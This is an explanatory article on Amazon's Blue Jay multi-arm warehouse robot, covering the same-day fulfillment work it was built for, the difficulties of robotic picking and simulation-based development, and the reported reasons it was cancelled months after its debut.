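# Amazon's Blue Jay warehouse robot and its cancellation

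## What job was Blue Jay built to do?

On October 22, 2025, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a ceiling-mounted system of several robot arms for its warehouses. The company stopped using it in January 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026), Business Insider reported the cancellation in February and Amazon confirmed it.

Amazon introduced Blue Jay as "an extra set of hands" for employees whose work involves reaching and lifting. It was meant to pick, stow and consolidate items in one place, doing the work of three separate stations. Amazon expected it to become a core technology of its same-day sites, which are warehouses near large cities that store popular items and pick and ship them within hours. The example of a phone charger moving through one of these warehouses shows what these three tasks involve.

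### From the truck to the driver's car

The charger arrives on a truck that may be nearly empty. *The Apotheosis of Point of Sale Data* (Phenomenal World, 2026) quotes a same-day worker, under the pseudonym Bryn, who described 53-foot trailers arriving with two or three pallets because customers were waiting for the goods. Workers unload the trailer and send its contents to a receiving station.

The next step is stowing, which means putting an incoming item into storage. A worker scans the charger and places it in a pod. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, describes pods as four-sided yellow bookcases with fabric shelves. Partitions divide the shelves into bins, and elastic bands across the front keep items from falling out when the pod moves. Different products share a bin, which packs the storage more tightly, and copies of the same product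 can sit in many pods, which makes one quicker to reach. Software tracks where each item is. Amazon's workers stow by hand more than 14 billion times a year.

When a customer orders the charger, a low mobile robot slides under the right pod, lifts it and carries it to a worker. A light shows the worker which bin to reach into, and the worker takes the charger out and checks it for damage, according to Amazon's walk-through of a large warehouse in San Marcos, Texas. Taking an ordered item out of storage is called picking. In San Marcos, the item then goes into a plastic tote and rides a conveyor to the packers. Same-day sites shorten the trip to the packers, and Amazon credits part of their speed to workers who pick directly to the packing stations.

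Consolidating means bringing together the items in one order or shipment. If the customer also ordered toothpaste, the two items have to be consolidated before they can leave in one bag. Amazon did not define the word when it announced Blue Jay, and it sometimes uses it to mean gathering stock to free up storage space. Here it refers only to orders and shipments.

A packer then puts the charger in a bag or box, and a conveyor takes the package to the other half of the building. Darius, another worker whom Phenomenal World interviewed, said a chain-link fence covered in black mesh separates the halves. Guards and metal detectors protect the side with unpackaged goods. The side with sealed envelopes is more open because nobody there can tell whether a package holds an iPhone or just an iPhone case.

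The last step is dispatch. EcommerceBytes' *How Amazon Uses 'Mini' Fulfillment Centers for Same-Day Orders* (2021) reported that workers sorted the packages by hand into carts, one for each delivery area. At the newest sites, a machine sticks a sorting label on each package and a second system pushes it toward the right cart. Amazon Flex drivers, gig workers who use their own cars, collect and deliver the packages.

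Amazon stores items of twenty pounds or more separately, on shelves up to forty feet high, and workers in harnesses ride up to them on a kind of forklift.

Machines carry the pods, run the belts and, in the newest buildings, label and sort sealed packages. People unload, stow, pick and pack, which covers nearly all the work that requires holding a loose product. In these accounts of same-day sites, robots bring the shelves and a person handles the products, although Amazon called the three stations that Blue Jay merged "robotic". Stowers and pickers make up about thirty percent of the staff at the newest sites, according to anonymous reports that Phenomenal World received. At the 2024 average of about 400 employees per site, that would be about 120 people per building across all shifts.

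### Why reaching and lifting cause strain

A charger weighs almost nothing, but some bins are hard to reach. The top row of a pod is about 2.4 meters (eight feet) off the floor, and workers climb a ladder to use it, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on an Ars Technica interview with Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon's robotics division. Workers have to squat to reach the bottom rows. Raised arms tire the shoulders, and a weight held away from the body strains the lower back more than one held close. Amazon's ergonomists want people to work in the "power zone", which Amazon defines as the space between mid-thigh and mid-chest. The company acknowledges that reaching overhead and squatting can lead to common workplace injuries.

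Repetition makes this worse, and Amazon's earlier robots made the work more repetitive. *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024) reports that before Amazon had mobile robots, pickers walked 10 to 20 miles a day between the shelves. Some hated the walking and welcomed the robots. But once the robots brought the shelves to the workers, Amazon expected them to pick more items per hour, and they repeated the same few movements more often.

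Injury data fit that account. IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), another Chinese summary of Ars Technica's reporting, cites an April 2025 study in the journal *ILR Review*. The researchers found 40% fewer serious injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries of the kind caused by repetitive motion. This may also explain why earlier counts disagreed, since a total that combines serious and minor injuries can be higher or lower in robotic warehouses. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, used Amazon's own filings for 2017 to 2020 and found higher injury rates in the robotic buildings. Amazon reported that injuries there were 8.5% lower in 2023. The two counts also cover different years.

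A machine that takes over the arm movements would address the part of the problem that the mobile robots made worse. It is less clear whether same-day sites needed it most. Bryn told Phenomenal World that the physical work there is "pretty easy" compared with many other warehouse jobs, and that people do not take issue with it. The article lists other problems for workers at these sites, including the pace of the work and favoritism by managers. But Bryn is only one worker and mostly works on the forklifts, so this account is weak evidence about a day spent at the pods. *Behind the scenes at an Amazon same-day fulfillment center (updated)* (Redmond, 2023) reported that when federal inspectors cited Amazon for ergonomic hazards at seven locations in 2023, the official who commented called the work in its fulfillment centers "physically demanding".

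### A small building with a deadline

An ordinary Amazon order passes through three buildings. It starts in a fulfillment center, which often covers a million square feet or more. It then goes to a sortation center, which routes it by zip code, and finally to a delivery station, where a van picks it up. A same-day site does all of this in one building, which averages about 220,000 square feet.

It can do so because it stocks far fewer products. According to Phenomenal World, it carries 100,000 to 150,000, the fastest sellers in the area, whereas Hudson and colleagues count more than a million different items in a single large warehouse. The site that Redmond visited in Woodland Park, New Jersey, held the 100,000 most popular products in the north of the state and replaced part of the selection every two or three months. It handled about 50,000 orders a day, and customers received their packages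 within five to seven hours.

In 2023 Amazon said it took an average of 11 minutes to get an order from picking to the outbound dock, more than an hour faster than in its traditional centers. Some sites have since added faster delivery services. Action News Jax found that Amazon Prime members within 15 miles of the warehouse in Jacksonville, Florida, could get one-hour delivery for $9.99. Every package has a cutoff, called the "critical pull time", by which workers must feed it into the sorting system to make its delivery window. Darius recalled managers getting agitated as the cutoff approached.

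These conditions explain much of Blue Jay's appeal. Storage takes up more than eighty percent of a same-day building, so floor space that three stations no longer need could hold more stock. The shorter product list should also help a robot by giving it fewer shapes and materials to handle, although regular changes to the selection reduce that advantage. The deadlines, however, make breakdowns more disruptive, because a warehouse that promises delivery by the evening has far less slack to absorb an hour's breakdown than one with two days to ship an order.

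Amazon could also have used a machine that worked in one same-day site in many others. Phenomenal World counted 46 of these sites in 2023 and 79 in February 2026, and an anonymous source told the magazine that Amazon planned to roughly double the number by 2027.

### The shelves moved first

Amazon's robot fleet began in 2012, when the company bought Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts firm whose squat robots carry shelves to people. Amazon developed the design further with models such as Hercules, which lifts about 567 kilograms (1,250 pounds) and navigates by reading floor markers. Robotic arms came later and at first handled sealed packages. Robin, the first arm that Amazon's robotics division deployed, moves packages from a conveyor onto mobile robots, while Cardinal takes one package from a pile, reads its label and places it in a cart. Sparrow moves loose products from containers into totes,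 and in 2025 Amazon added Vulcan, an arm with force sensing that works on the fabric pods. Amazon announced its one-millionth robot at the end of June 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025). Dresser said in October 2026 that most of the fleet moves and transports goods, and that the arms number only in the thousands.

The imbalance exists because carrying a pod is easier for a robot than getting one object out of a crowded bin. A robot that carries a pod does not need to identify what is in it. All pods are much the same to lift, the floor is a marked grid, and Amazon keeps everyone except authorized specialists out of the area where these robots drive. The remaining problem is largely navigation and traffic, which central software can plan for. The Kiva system left the picking to the person at the station.

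An arm that stows or picks items has none of these advantages, and Hudson and colleagues list the difficulties it faces. New products arrive all the time, and the warehouse's records give only their approximate weight and size, with no certain information about their shape or how far they bend. The bins are so full that the robot has to push other items aside to make room. The elastic bands get in the way of the gripper and, because they are partly transparent, interfere with ordinary 3D cameras. The walls of the bin and a one-inch lip at the front rule out many of the arm positions and camera angles that work in demonstrations on an open table. Unlike a wrong turn by a mobile robot, a mistake by the arm can break an item or drop it on the floor.

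From 2015, Amazon sought help with this through an annual contest in which university teams built robots to move household items between a shelf and a tote. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017), a paper about one such robot, called matching a human picker's accuracy, dexterity and agility "still far too challenging". The contest was also easier than real warehouse work, because its robots handled only tens of different items, while a working warehouse has to handle millions.

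Speed makes the job harder still. Amazon's engineers designed the robot in *Stow* to handle 80% of the items in a warehouse at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day. Even so, a person at the start of the line takes each item out of its tote, checks it for damage and decides whether to pass it to the robot.

The order in which Amazon automated its warehouses also made commercial sense. Robots that carried shelves to workers saved them miles of walking without having to touch a product. The journalist Brad Stone, cited by Phenomenal World, estimates that this at least tripled the efficiency of stowing and picking. Any further savings at the stations had to come from the handling itself, and Blue Jay was an attempt to automate three kinds of handling at once.

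## How did Blue Jay work, and how was it built in about a year?

Blue Jay's arms gripped items with suction cups and hung from a track resembling a conveyor, according to RTTNews' *Amazon Unveils 'Blue Jay' Robot System And Smart Glasses For Workers*. The number of arms is uncertain. A3, a North American trade association for automation companies, reported three when Amazon unveiled the machine. The following week, A3's newsletter *Accessible prosthetics and warehouse smarts* (2025) called Blue Jay a "relatively compact, six-arm system". Amazon wrote only of "multiple" arms. It is also unclear whether the arms slid along the track or were fixed in place.

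Amazon built Blue Jay in Massachusetts and tested it at one warehouse in South Carolina, according to Inside Retail. At the launch event, Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, called it "three assembly lines of robotics all in one", according to Jamie Broadnax, a journalist in the audience. Amazon wrote that the robot's arms picked, stowed and consolidated items "simultaneously".

The three stations can be merged because their tasks are physically much alike. In stowing, picking and consolidating, an arm takes an object out of one container and puts it into another. If the same arms can reach all the containers, software can decide minute by minute which job each arm does. When no stock is arriving, the arms can pick or consolidate, whereas a station that only stows would be idle.

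Amazon published no algorithm, speed or error rate for Blue Jay. It compared the machine to a juggler with "tens of thousands of items" in the air, but did not say over what period. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon melds AI with robotics and smart glasses to streamline deliveries* (2025) put the output at "thousands of items per day". That is too vague to be useful, since over a 20-hour day 2,000 items would be 100 an hour and 9,000 would be 450. Amazon also did not say in its announcement whether the arms reached into crowded fabric pods or into open containers, which are much easier for a robot.

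### One item, start to finish

Whatever software Blue Jay used, it would have had to recognize an item, choose an arm and a grip, move without hitting anything, and put the item down. Other robotics teams have published work on each step that shows where the difficulties are.

Recognizing an item means finding its outline in a camera image, often with other products on top of or beside it. *Training-free Suction Grasp Detection for Deformed Aseptic Cartons Using Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this for crumpled drink cartons. A general-purpose AI model from Google finds the carton in a picture taken from above, and a second model traces its edges. A third program then scores the surface for places where a 15-millimeter-wide suction cup could hold.

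Picks are much easier to plan with suction than with fingers, because fingers need room on two sides of an object, while a suction cup needs only one exposed patch smooth enough to seal. Robot builders have known this since Amazon's picking contests, according to *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025). That paper describes a model trained on records of past picks in working warehouses, labeled by whether they had succeeded, to predict whether a new grasp would hold. By contrast, Amazon said it trained Blue Jay's controlling model in simulation.

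With several arms, the software also has to decide which arm to move. The nearest free arm can be a poor choice if its path would block two other arms.

Next, a planner has to work out the arm's movement, checking at many points along a proposed path whether any part of the arm would touch a container, the track or another moving arm. *VAMP-MR* (2026), a paper on faster planning for groups of arms, reports that these collision checks take the largest share of computing time in almost every stage. With the paper's method, a standard planner worked out the motion of four arms in under a second on average. Even a second is a noticeable part of a cycle that lasts only a few seconds, so a busy machine would have to plan the next move while it carries out the current one.

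Coordination quickly gets harder as arms are added. Describing the posture of an arm with seven joints takes seven numbers, so a planner for eight such arms has to handle 56 at once. *RoboBallet* (2025) reports a neural network that did this for up to eight arms sharing 40 tasks, although the tasks only involved reaching a position, not grasping anything. The network's computing time grows with the square of the number of robots, because any two arms could collide, and there are three pairs among three arms but fifteen among six. The disagreement over Blue Jay's arm count therefore matters when judging how hard the robot was to coordinate.

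Finally, the arm lowers the item and releases the vacuum. The item has to land where it fits and stay there, and the warehouse software has to record the right location. A product in the wrong container is effectively lost until someone finds it.

### What three arms can do in an hour

Poor coordination reduces how many items the arms can move, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one arm takes six seconds to fetch an item, carry it, release it and return, so it makes 600 moves an hour. Three arms can make at most 1,800, if none ever waits for another. If each arm waits a quarter of the time because a neighbor is in the way or using the same container, the total falls to 1,350.

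Six seconds is a realistic cycle for current equipment. *Pickalo* (2026), a low-cost robot that takes parts out of a bin, averaged 578 to 616 picks an hour for three kinds of object, or about one every six seconds. Its task was easier because it handled the same few shapes repeatedly. The stowing robot that Hudson and colleagues built for Amazon's fabric pods had a target of only 300 items an hour.

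Good scheduling can recover some of the lost time. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) describes a robot whose two suction arms shared one vacuum pump, so one arm often had to wait for the other. The researchers let the cameras work ahead of the arms and wrote rules for which arm could use the pump. Indoors, with simulated apple positions, each attempt took 31% less time than the 5.29 seconds their earlier robot needed, which raised the rate from about 680 attempts an hour to about 990. They timed the arm movements and did not count successful picks.

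An extra arm also needs enough work within its reach. *Fast Heuristic Scheduling and Trajectory Planning for Robotic Fruit Harvesters* (Zhu and Vougioukas, 2025) simulated a harvester with up to 12 arms. Output rose in proportion to the number of arms where fruit was plentiful, but each additional arm contributed less where fruit was sparse, because the arms spent longer traveling between fruits. A warehouse machine would face the same limit if conveyors or mobile robots brought containers too slowly.

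A product may also take several moves to process. If stowing it, picking it and adding it to its order each take one move, 1,350 moves an hour amount to 450 products. If an arm can take a product from storage straight to its order, the figure is 675. The same-day site in New Jersey that handled about 50,000 orders a day would need at least six machines, each handling 450 products an hour for 20 hours a day, even if every order contained only one item.

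The missing figure for Blue Jay's error rate is at least as important as the missing figure for its speed. *Pickalo* succeeded in 96.1% to 98.8% of its attempts, depending on the object. At 1,350 attempts an hour, that would mean about 16 to 52 failed grasps. Many of these would need only a second try, but a dropped item can stop the work until a person removes it, and in a shared space it can stop all the arms.

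### What the 75% figure covers

The only performance figure Amazon published was that Blue Jay could pick, stow and consolidate "approximately 75% of all the various types of items" stored at its sites. Several outlets shortened this. Inside Retail wrote of 75% of items, and SiliconANGLE applied the figure to the goods at the test site. A3 noted that The New York Times had just reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team hoped to automate up to 75% of operations, but that figure is unrelated to Blue Jay's.

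The 75% figure counts types of products, and some types sell far more than others. For example, a machine might handle three of the four products in a warehouse. If those three sell 10 units a day each and the fourth sells 70, the machine handles 75% of the types but only 30% of the units. If the three sell 30 each and the fourth sells 10, it handles 90% of the units. Amazon did not publish the share of units Blue Jay could handle, so that share could be well above or below 75%.

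The 75% figure may also not hold at the same-day sites Blue Jay was meant for. Amazon was referring to the items stored at "our sites", which include large warehouses with a far wider range of products. A same-day site's smaller selection may be easier or harder for suction cups to handle. If the 75% applied there too, people would still have to handle at least 25,000 of the site's 100,000 or more types of product.

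Orders with several items make the gap larger. Suppose that the 75% figure also applied to units, and that whether the machine could handle one item in an order didn't depend on whether it could handle the others. The machine could then complete 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of two-item orders and 42% of three-item orders.

| Items in the order | Orders completed if items are independent | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
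|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 56% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 42% | 25% | 75% |

Independence is a simplifying assumption. Someone who buys one floppy item, such as a T-shirt, may well buy another, which would concentrate the difficult items in fewer orders and leave more orders that the machine can finish. Real orders would fall between the limits in the last two columns. The share is highest when difficult items always come together and lowest when they are spread across as many orders as possible.

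When Blue Jay cannot finish an order, a person has to fetch the missing item, and then a person or machine has to combine it with the rest of the order. Blue Jay was supposed to take over this consolidation work. A site would have to keep some manual stations and make room for the handover, which reduces the floor space that Blue Jay saves.

Amazon also did not define what counts as being able to handle a type of item. An arm that lifts a bottle of shampoo 19 times out of 20 can handle it in a demonstration, but it would fail regularly in a warehouse, where it repeats the movement all day.

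### A year instead of three

Amazon said Blue Jay went from "concept to production in just over a year", compared with three or more years for its earlier arms Robin, Cardinal and Sparrow. Brady credited AI with cutting the time to design, build and deploy the machine by about two-thirds, according to Digital Journal's *Amazon uses AI to make robots better warehouse workers*, an AFP report. Amazon made this speed a large part of its presentation. A3 noted that Amazon usually talks about the technology when it reveals a robot, and that robotics companies had begun to use fast development as a selling point.

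Amazon attributed the short development time mainly to digital twins. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026), a paper about a widely used robot simulator, defines a digital twin as a virtual model that mirrors a real system and stays synchronized with it through sensor data. Amazon used the term more loosely, for "an advanced form of simulation" with realistic physics. The looser use makes sense for a machine still in design, since there is no real one to mirror yet.

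Engineers who work with digital twins first build a virtual copy of the arms, grippers, containers and products. They hang the arms in one arrangement, simulate many picks and look at how often the arms collide, fail to reach something or stand idle. Then they move an arm or change a gripper and run the simulation again. With real hardware, each change could mean new parts and days of reassembly. Amazon said its engineers went through "dozens of prototypes" with the help of digital twins, but it did not say how many were physically built.

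The same simulation can train the software. Brady told Inside Retail that Amazon trained the foundation model that ran Blue Jay "through simulation alone". A foundation model is a large neural network that learns from broad data and can be used for many tasks, which in this case included grasping objects. Simulation suits this kind of training because the simulator records the exact position of every object and can score each attempt automatically. Brady said the simulated results also gave Amazon confidence in the overall design before the team built it. The engineers then worked on the differences between the simulation and the real machine.

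NVIDIA (2025) also attributed the short development time to "simulation training". This adds little independent support, because NVIDIA sells the chips and simulation software that Amazon uses.

The comparison of one year with three is weaker than it looks because Amazon did not define "production", though simulation plausibly saved a lot of time. The same announcement described Blue Jay as "being tested in production" at a single facility, which suggests it was handling real stock on a trial basis. At the launch, Brady told employees that "these systems are not experiments". Yet after the project ended, Amazon confirmed that Blue Jay had been a prototype, which it had not clearly stated before, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*. If the three years for the older robots ran until they were ready for many warehouses, and Blue Jay's one year ended with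 a prototype at one site, the two periods are not directly comparable.

Amazon acknowledged that Blue Jay also drew on data and experience from its existing robots. The company had already learned a good deal about cameras, grippers and the products in its warehouses from working on Robin and its successors, so Blue Jay's development in effect began years earlier. This complicates Brady's statement about training in simulation alone, though both can be true if Amazon used data from the fleet to make the simulation realistic.

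Staff from Covariant, a company that trained AI for robots that pick and place objects, may also have helped, though this is speculation. Amazon hired them in August 2024. A3's article on Blue Jay raises this possibility because Covariant's specialty fits the machine and the hiring took place a little over a year before the launch. The article offers no other evidence, and Amazon did not mention Covariant in its announcement.

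### Where simulation and reality differ

Suction is one of the harder things to simulate accurately. *A Survey* (2025), a review of robot simulators, explains that users of the physics engine MuJoCo typically detect when the cup touches an object and then apply a force or create a virtual link between the two, with limited accuracy. Another simulator, Gazebo, creates a joint at the point of contact. Isaac Sim and some others have built-in suction tools, which are easier to use. A virtual link can hold where a real cup would lose its seal because a wrinkle, a hole or a dusty surface let in air. Amazon did not describe how its own simulator handled suction, so it may have used a more accurate method.

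Suction can fail completely on soft packaging. *A Real-World Grasping-in-Clutter Performance Evaluation Benchmark for Robotic Food Waste Sorting* (2026) tested three kinds of gripper on single objects with a real robot, making 15 attempts per object category with each gripper. The suction gripper never succeeded on plastic bags or mesh bags because it could not form a stable seal. A new T-shirt in a tight plastic sleeve is easier to grip than a discarded bag, so this does not mean that Blue Jay failed on bagged goods. But a simulator that attaches the cup on contact would have counted those failures as successes.

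Soft objects cause problems beyond the seal because they change shape as the arm lifts them. Many simulations avoid this by treating everything as rigid, but the difficulty is shrinking. In *SimWeaver* (2026), researchers trained robots entirely in simulation on five tasks with cloth and bags, then ran them on real hardware 23 times per task. The robots succeeded 91% of the time on average, and in 20 of 23 attempts at the task closest to warehouse work, putting a snack into a plastic bag and lifting it. Each model learned only one task, however, while Blue Jay was supposed to handle most of Amazon's product range.

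Rigid boxes are among the easier objects to simulate. *RoboBPP* (2025), a study of robots that stack boxes, tested its simulation with a large industrial arm and a suction gripper in an office-supplies manufacturer's warehouse. Boxes that stayed in place in the simulation also stayed in place when the real arm put them down.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured the gap more systematically. For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a digital twin of a small hobby arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. The tasks were to put household objects into a bin, next to another object or between two others, or to move them in a given direction. Hickok tested five control programs, none of them trained on data from the real setup, both in the twin and on the physical arm. The room and some of the objects were new to the programs. The programs ranked in the same order in both tests, but each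 did 9 to 31 percentage points better in the twin. All the simulated objects were rigid.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, found much closer agreement between simulation and reality. They compared 22 combinations of robot and task, including sorting, stacking and folding textiles, using matching layouts and equal numbers of trials in both. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by the share of its stages that the robot completed. Simulated scores differed from real ones by 0.04 on average, and were at most 0.11 too low or 0.08 too high. The correlation between them was 0.97, where 1 is the maximum.

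Part of the reason is careful calibration. For most of the robots, the team measured properties such as joint friction and adjusted the simulation to match. In the 14 comparisons where the researchers had scores from before and after, this reduced the average error from 0.055 to 0.044, so the agreement was already good before the adjustment. It probably matters more that Yang and colleagues trained their models on data from real robots and then tested them in simulation, whereas Hickok's programs went from simulation to reality. A model trained in a simulator can come to depend on the simulator's errors, for instance on a grip that would slip in real life. Blue Jay also went from simulation to reality, if Brady's description is right.

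The size of the gap on a hobby arm is weak evidence of its size on an industrial machine built by Amazon's engineers, but the pattern is more informative. Amazon needed a simulation that could rank dozens of prototypes correctly, and Hickok's results show that even an overoptimistic one can do that. But deciding whether the winner was good enough for a warehouse required knowing its actual success rate. Simulation could therefore have sped up the design a great deal and still led the company to overestimate the finished machine. There is no public evidence on whether this happened with Blue Jay.

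Wear causes problems more slowly. A suction cup that makes 600 moves an hour for 20 hours a day touches 12,000 items daily, and its rim gradually loses its shape. Cameras also shift, and joints loosen. Hickok cites a robot testing facility that reported a misaligned camera and objects that wore down during the tests. A simulated arm doesn't wear unless someone programs it to, and the data needed to simulate wear come from machines that have already run for months. A project that takes little more than a year leaves less time to collect them.

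Engineers can use tools such as NVIDIA Isaac Sim to lay out a virtual warehouse with shelves and conveyors and check whether a machine fits. But a physics simulation does not show what a factory will charge to make a hundred machines, whether an existing roof can carry the track, how long a site must close for the installation, or how a technician reaches a broken arm above a running conveyor. Adding three more arms to a simulated prototype takes some computing time, but in a warehouse Amazon has to buy, hang, wire and maintain each one.

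## When did Amazon stop Blue Jay, and what reasons were given?

Amazon stopped Blue Jay about three months after unveiling it in Milpitas, California, on October 22, 2025, when the test in South Carolina was already running. TechRepublic dates the halt to January 2026, and heise online's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service* places it at the end of that month. Business Insider first reported the halt on February 17, citing people familiar with the project, and Amazon then confirmed it to TechCrunch. On February 25, Amazon added a note to its October announcement saying it was "no longer utilizing Blue Jay in operations".

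Amazon halted Blue Jay in January, between ten weeks and a little over 14 weeks (101 days) after unveiling it on October 22. TechRadar wrote that the project lasted less than six months, which is true but suggests a longer run. heise online's figure of four months fits the time until Business Insider's report better than the time until the halt. Thubron, in *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit*, dated the halt itself to February. None of these figures measures how long the robot worked, because testing began before the unveiling and Amazon did not say when.

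Amazon unveiled Blue Jay just before what it called the year's busiest shopping season. If the test ran through the holidays, the team saw the robot work under the heaviest load of the year, then stopped it within weeks. That would have been a natural time for a review, but no account describes one.

### What Amazon confirmed

Most of Amazon's account comes from one spokesperson, Terrence Clark, who said that Blue Jay had been a prototype and that Amazon was "always experimenting" with ways to improve work and service. Tangermann's *Amazon’s Shiny New Warehouse Robot Just Failed in Spectacular Style* quotes a statement to TechCrunch in which Clark added that Amazon was speeding up its use of the underlying technology and that "nearly all of the technologies are being carried over".

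Clark gave no reason for the halt in published statements and did not dispute the reasons that unnamed sources gave. Tangermann concluded that the reason remained unclear. heise online wrote that Amazon had "dismantled" Blue Jay, but Amazon confirmed only that it had stopped using the robot.

"Nearly all" is hard to check because Amazon did not list the technologies. A machine like Blue Jay consists of a track and its supports, arms, grippers, cameras, control software and the simulation tools behind that software. Amazon could drop only the track and supports and still fairly say it kept nearly all of the technologies, even if those parts made the machine too expensive.

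Clark's statement is weak evidence about what went wrong. A company that keeps its grasping software probably thinks the software works, so the statement fits a problem with the machine's construction better than a problem with picking. But Amazon had an obvious interest in presenting the cancellation of a heavily publicized robot as a change of use, and it might have said much the same if picking had been the problem.

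### Was it a prototype all along?

Amazon's October wording can be consistent with calling Blue Jay a "prototype". A company can test a prototype "in production" by putting one early machine to work on real stock. The February note also suggests this kind of use, since Amazon could only stop using Blue Jay "in operations" if it had used the machine there. Amazon's phrase "core technology" was a forecast that Blue Jay would take on that role at its same-day sites "over time". That did not happen, though some of the machine's parts may still take on the role.

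Two other statements are harder to reconcile with the later account. One is the claim that Blue Jay had reached production in just over a year, because a prototype on trial at one site is not in production in the usual manufacturing sense. The other is Brady's assurance to warehouse employees, reported by AFP, that the new systems were not experiments but "real tools built for you". Four months later, Clark explained the end of Blue Jay by saying that Amazon was always experimenting. Brady was talking about several systems, but Blue Jay was the main new robot among them.

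Amazon's announcement raised readers' expectations too high, mostly because it omitted that the machine on trial was still a prototype. SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon would introduce the system in many more facilities, including "thousands" of same-day sites, but Phenomenal World counted only 79 such sites in February 2026. Brady encouraged the optimism at the event by telling the audience to "expect more rapid development cycles like this".

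### What the unnamed sources said

Anonymous sources told Business Insider why Amazon halted Blue Jay. TechRepublic summarizes their reasons as cost, manufacturing complexity and implementation challenges. Other outlets relied on the same Business Insider report, so their agreement does not confirm it independently. They also disagree about the implementation challenges.

heise online wrote of problems during operation. Jacobs, in *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*, wrote instead of complex installation demands, "particularly due to its ceiling-mounted structure". Ekpotu (2026), in *Robots Rise, Humans Fall*, listed "poor performance" and attributed all the reasons to Amazon, although the company's published statements contain none of them.

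These versions describe different failures. Problems during operation mean that the robot ran badly, but one that is hard to install may still work well once it hangs from the ceiling. The word "implementation" can cover both. Jacobs gives the most specific account, but TechRepublic and heise online do not connect the difficulties to the ceiling mount, so that detail is less certain. The claim of "poor performance" has the least support.

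Tangermann took the cancellation as a sign that advances in AI are hard to apply in the messy physical world. That may be true of robots in general, but none of these accounts reports that Blue Jay dropped items, failed to recognize them or picked too slowly. People who had worked on the robot may also have preferred to blame its price, but readers can't judge how likely that is without knowing who they were.

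### How a working machine can cost too much

No source gave Blue Jay's cost, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one machine costs $2 million to buy and $1 million to install. It saves $600,000 a year in labor and costs $150,000 a year to maintain, so the net savings are $450,000 a year. At that rate, recovering the initial $3 million would take 6.7 years, or 4.4 years without the installation cost.

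If each worker costs the company $50,000 a year, which is also an invented figure, the machine would have to do the work of 12 people to save $600,000. Amazon wrote that Blue Jay let employees move from stowing to quality control and problem-solving. If so, Amazon still pays their wages, and it saves money only if it would otherwise have hired people for those other tasks or if the same staff can handle more orders.

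The payback time changes considerably when one of the assumptions does.

| Invented case | Spent on purchase and installation | Saved per year after upkeep | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $3.0 million | $450,000 | 6.7 years |
| No installation cost | $2.0 million | $450,000 | 4.4 years |
| Company moves the machine once and pays for installation again | $4.0 million | $450,000 | 8.9 years |
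| Purchase and installation cost 50% more | $4.5 million | $450,000 | 10 years |
| Labor savings are 25% lower | $3.0 million | $300,000 | 10 years |

A 25% drop in labor savings hurts the investment as much as a 50% rise in the initial cost, because upkeep costs stay the same when savings fall. Savings could easily fall short for a machine like Blue Jay, which left about a quarter of item types for people to handle.

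Payback time also doesn't account for money saved ten years from now being worth less than money today. Companies adjust for this by discounting future savings, for instance by 10% a year. At that rate, saving $450,000 a year for ten years is worth about $2.8 million today. That is well above the $2 million the machine costs on its own but less than the $3 million it costs with installation, so in this example the installation cost alone determines whether the machine is worth buying.

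Amazon could have afforded Blue Jay. *Amazon cuts jobs in robotics division amid cost reductions* (Vimal, 2026) reported that the company's capital spending could reach $200 billion in 2026, most of it related to AI data centers. "High cost" therefore probably means a poor return compared with other ways of spending the money.

Suppose a simpler robot costs $1.2 million with installation and saves $300,000 a year after upkeep. It does less work than the larger machine in the basic example but pays for itself in four years. With $6 million, the company could buy two of the larger machines and save $900,000 a year, or five of the simpler ones and save $1.5 million. If it has enough suitable work for all five, it should choose the simpler robot. Money already spent developing the larger machine should not affect the choice, since canceling the project does not recover it.

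### Building and hanging the machine

Engineers can build a single prototype by hand, adjust it until it works and stay nearby to fix it, but in a factory, workers who did not design the robot have to build many copies from parts that vary slightly. This is especially demanding when several arms share a track, because the control software needs the exact position of each one. An arm that is a centimeter out of place may miss an item or hit its neighbor. Technicians would have to calibrate every copy, and do it again whenever they replaced an arm.

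The price of each machine also depends on how many the company orders. Suppose it costs $20 million, another invented figure, to prepare a factory, test the final design and set up a supply of spare parts. That adds $200,000 to the price of each machine in an order of 100, but $2 million in an order of ten, which would double the purchase price in the basic example. A higher price makes the machine worthwhile at fewer sites, and the smaller order then raises the price again. Business Insider also reported that Amazon was changing the design of its same-day warehouses, which could have reduced the number of places for Blue Jay.

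Installation is another problem, because a machine on the ceiling has to hang from the roof or from a steel frame built for it. A warehouse roof already supports its own weight, lights, sprinkler pipes and sometimes snow. Engineers would have to check whether it could also support several arms that start and stop every few seconds. Those movements can shake the track, which throws the arms off target. Some of this work has to be repeated at every site because buildings differ. A robot on the floor usually stands on a concrete slab designed for heavy loads.

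In an existing warehouse, the installers would also have to work above conveyors and storage. If a same-day site that handles 50,000 orders a day, like the one in New Jersey, closed for a week, Amazon would have to send 350,000 orders elsewhere. Amazon could avoid much of this by designing new buildings around the machine, so installation would cost the most at its existing sites.

Operating problems could also have outweighed the benefits of combining three stations. If each arm works 98% of the time, faults occur independently, and a fault in any arm stops the whole machine, then three arms would all be working 94% of the time, and six arms 89%. Over a 20-hour day, the three-arm machine would be stopped for about 1.2 hours and the six-arm machine for 2.3. Three separate one-arm stations would each lose only 24 minutes, and the other two could keep working while one was stopped.

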